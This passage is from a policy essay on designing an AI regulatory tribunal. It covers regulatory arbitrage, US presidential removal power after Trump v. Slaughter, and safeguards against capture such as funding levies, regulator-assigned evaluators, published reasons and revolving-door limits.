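Hugh McKay moved his factory to a shire beyond the reach of the wages boards. An AI developer could move more easily in some ways, because its customers can use a model from anywhere. A law that applied only to models trained inside the country would encourage companies to train them elsewhere. The EU avoids this by regulating any general-purpose model that a company puts on the European market.

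Companies can threaten to leave the market. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. Meta kept some of its models out of Europe in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation. The threat is more believable in a small country than in the EU or the United States, where a company would give up a large part of its revenue. A small country's tribunal might do better to accept a larger country's test results than to set its own requirements.

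Foreign open-weight models are harder to regulate. A tribunal could forbid local businesses to host one, but it could not stop people from downloading it, and a developer with no local office or sales has little to fear from a fine. Domestic companies would use this to argue for weaker rules, as the boot manufacturers did in 1897. The argument is reasonable if a foreign model is as capable and actually available. A tribunal should ask for evidence of both, since companies have an incentive to exaggerate how strong their foreign competition is.

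### Control by the president

A US president now has far more power over any federal body that might regulate AI. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The statute allowed their removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but the reason he gave them was that keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

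Slaughter relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision about the same agency and the same words. The U.S. Supreme Court had upheld the protection from dismissal because it regarded the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial, rather than executive. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court overruled that decision by six votes to three. It reasoned that the constitution gives the executive power to the president, who can't do all the work alone. The officials who exercise that power for the president must therefore answer to the president, and in the Court's view they do so only if the president can dismiss them.

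The Court treated the powers to write binding rules, decide cases against companies and sue them in federal court as executive. A federal AI tribunal would have at least the first two, so the president could almost certainly dismiss its members at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably do the same to members of dozens of existing commissions. In an earlier emergency ruling, the Court had let Trump dismiss members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That commission writes safety standards for household products, so it is one of the closer American models for an AI safety body.

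The Court left some independence in place. On the same day, it ruled five to four (Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026) that Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, could stay in her job while her own case continued. It upheld the governors' protection because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which goes back to the country's first national banks. An AI regulator created in 2027 could not claim a similar tradition.

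The Court also left open whether Congress can protect judges of specialist courts such as the Tax Court. An AI court that only decided individual cases might qualify, but another body would have to write the rules. Australia separated the two jobs in a similar way after the Boilermakers' case, for different reasons.

Congress has other tools, but they can leave a body unable to act. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a bare majority to approve a decision. If a five-member AI commission had three members from the president's party and needed four votes for any decision, the president's party would need support from at least one of the other two members. But the president could fire both of them, and the remaining three could not decide anything. The National Labor Relations Board had too few members to decide cases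 for most of 2025 after Trump fired one of them.

If developers needed the commission's permission to release a frontier model, an empty commission would stop every release, and the companies themselves would press the president to fill the seats. If they could release anything the commission had not forbidden, emptying it would be an easy way to deregulate. Requiring permission would therefore give the body some political protection, as well as putting the burden of proof on developers. But Congress might respond to a halt in releases by repealing the requirement.

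*Slaughter* concerns the president's powers under the federal constitution, so it doesn't prevent California from protecting members of a state commission from the governor. Congress could still override the commission's rules. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override some state laws.

Legal protection against dismissal doesn't always work. Members of Australia's federal industrial commission could be removed only at the request of both houses of parliament. But in 1989 a Labor government abolished the commission, set up a new one and appointed almost all the old members to it, leaving out Justice James Staples, whose outspoken decisions had annoyed governments and employers.

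A government can also keep a body but change what it does. Mehta notes that in 2025 the Trump administration redirected the federal centre that tests AI models towards standards and innovation. In 2023 American regulators tightened the rules for designating large financial companies as risky, and in 2026 they proposed reversing part of that change.

### Which safeguards would help?

The choice of chair matters most when the two sides disagree. Victoria's employers gained a veto over wage rises when they could pick the chair. The companies and the public's representatives could choose an AI chair together, or a senior judge could choose if they failed to agree, and the chair could serve one long, non-renewable term. This might work in Australia or Britain. In the United States, under the constitution, the president appoints senior federal officials with the Senate's consent, and after *Slaughter*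 a long term wouldn't protect them from dismissal.

Companies or governments could also control the body through its funding. A compulsory levy on developers would spare it from asking the legislature for money every year, and a levy of 0.1 per cent on a company with revenue of $50 billion would raise $50 million. If payment were voluntary, companies could threaten to withhold it. A legislature could still cut a protected budget by changing the law. Congress had the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draw its money from the Federal Reserve, and the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024, but the next year Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

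Who pays the outside evaluators may matter even more, and there is good experimental evidence on this. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the regulator instead assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

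Measuring smoke is much simpler than testing an AI model. The experiment also changed several things at once, so we can't credit the central fund alone for the results. But Gujarat's old system was very close to what Anthropic's draft proposed, with companies choosing and paying the people who checked them. An AI body could copy the reform at little cost by collecting the fees itself and assigning an evaluator to each model.

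Publishing reasons would take little effort and would help outsiders to spot a captured body. If the body had to explain each decision, list its meetings with companies and answer the public advocate's main objections, journalists could see when it had copied a developer's argument. Hancock could show how weak the basis for seven shillings was largely because Higgins had written down his reasoning. When a decision relied on secret tests, the body would need to write a private version of its reasons, which the public advocate should be able to read.

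Appeals protect companies from a hostile government, but they can also help companies gain control of the body, because a rich developer can challenge every strict decision while nobody challenges the lenient ones. The public advocate should therefore have the same right to appeal against an approval as the developer has against a refusal. Judges could check whether the body followed the law and considered the evidence, without repeating the technical assessment. A safeguard should normally stay in force during the appeal, because otherwise the developer could publish the model's weights before losing the case.

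None of this would work if the body relied on the companies to explain their own test results. It needs engineers who can run tests themselves, and it would have to pay far more than an ordinary government office to keep them. It would also need to stop them from using the job mainly to get a better one. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired staff from the US board that inspects auditors of public companies and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI developer would find advance notice of a safety test at least as useful, so engineers who leave the body should have to wait a year or two before joining a company they have tested. The body would have to pay them for some of that time, or few good engineers would take the job.
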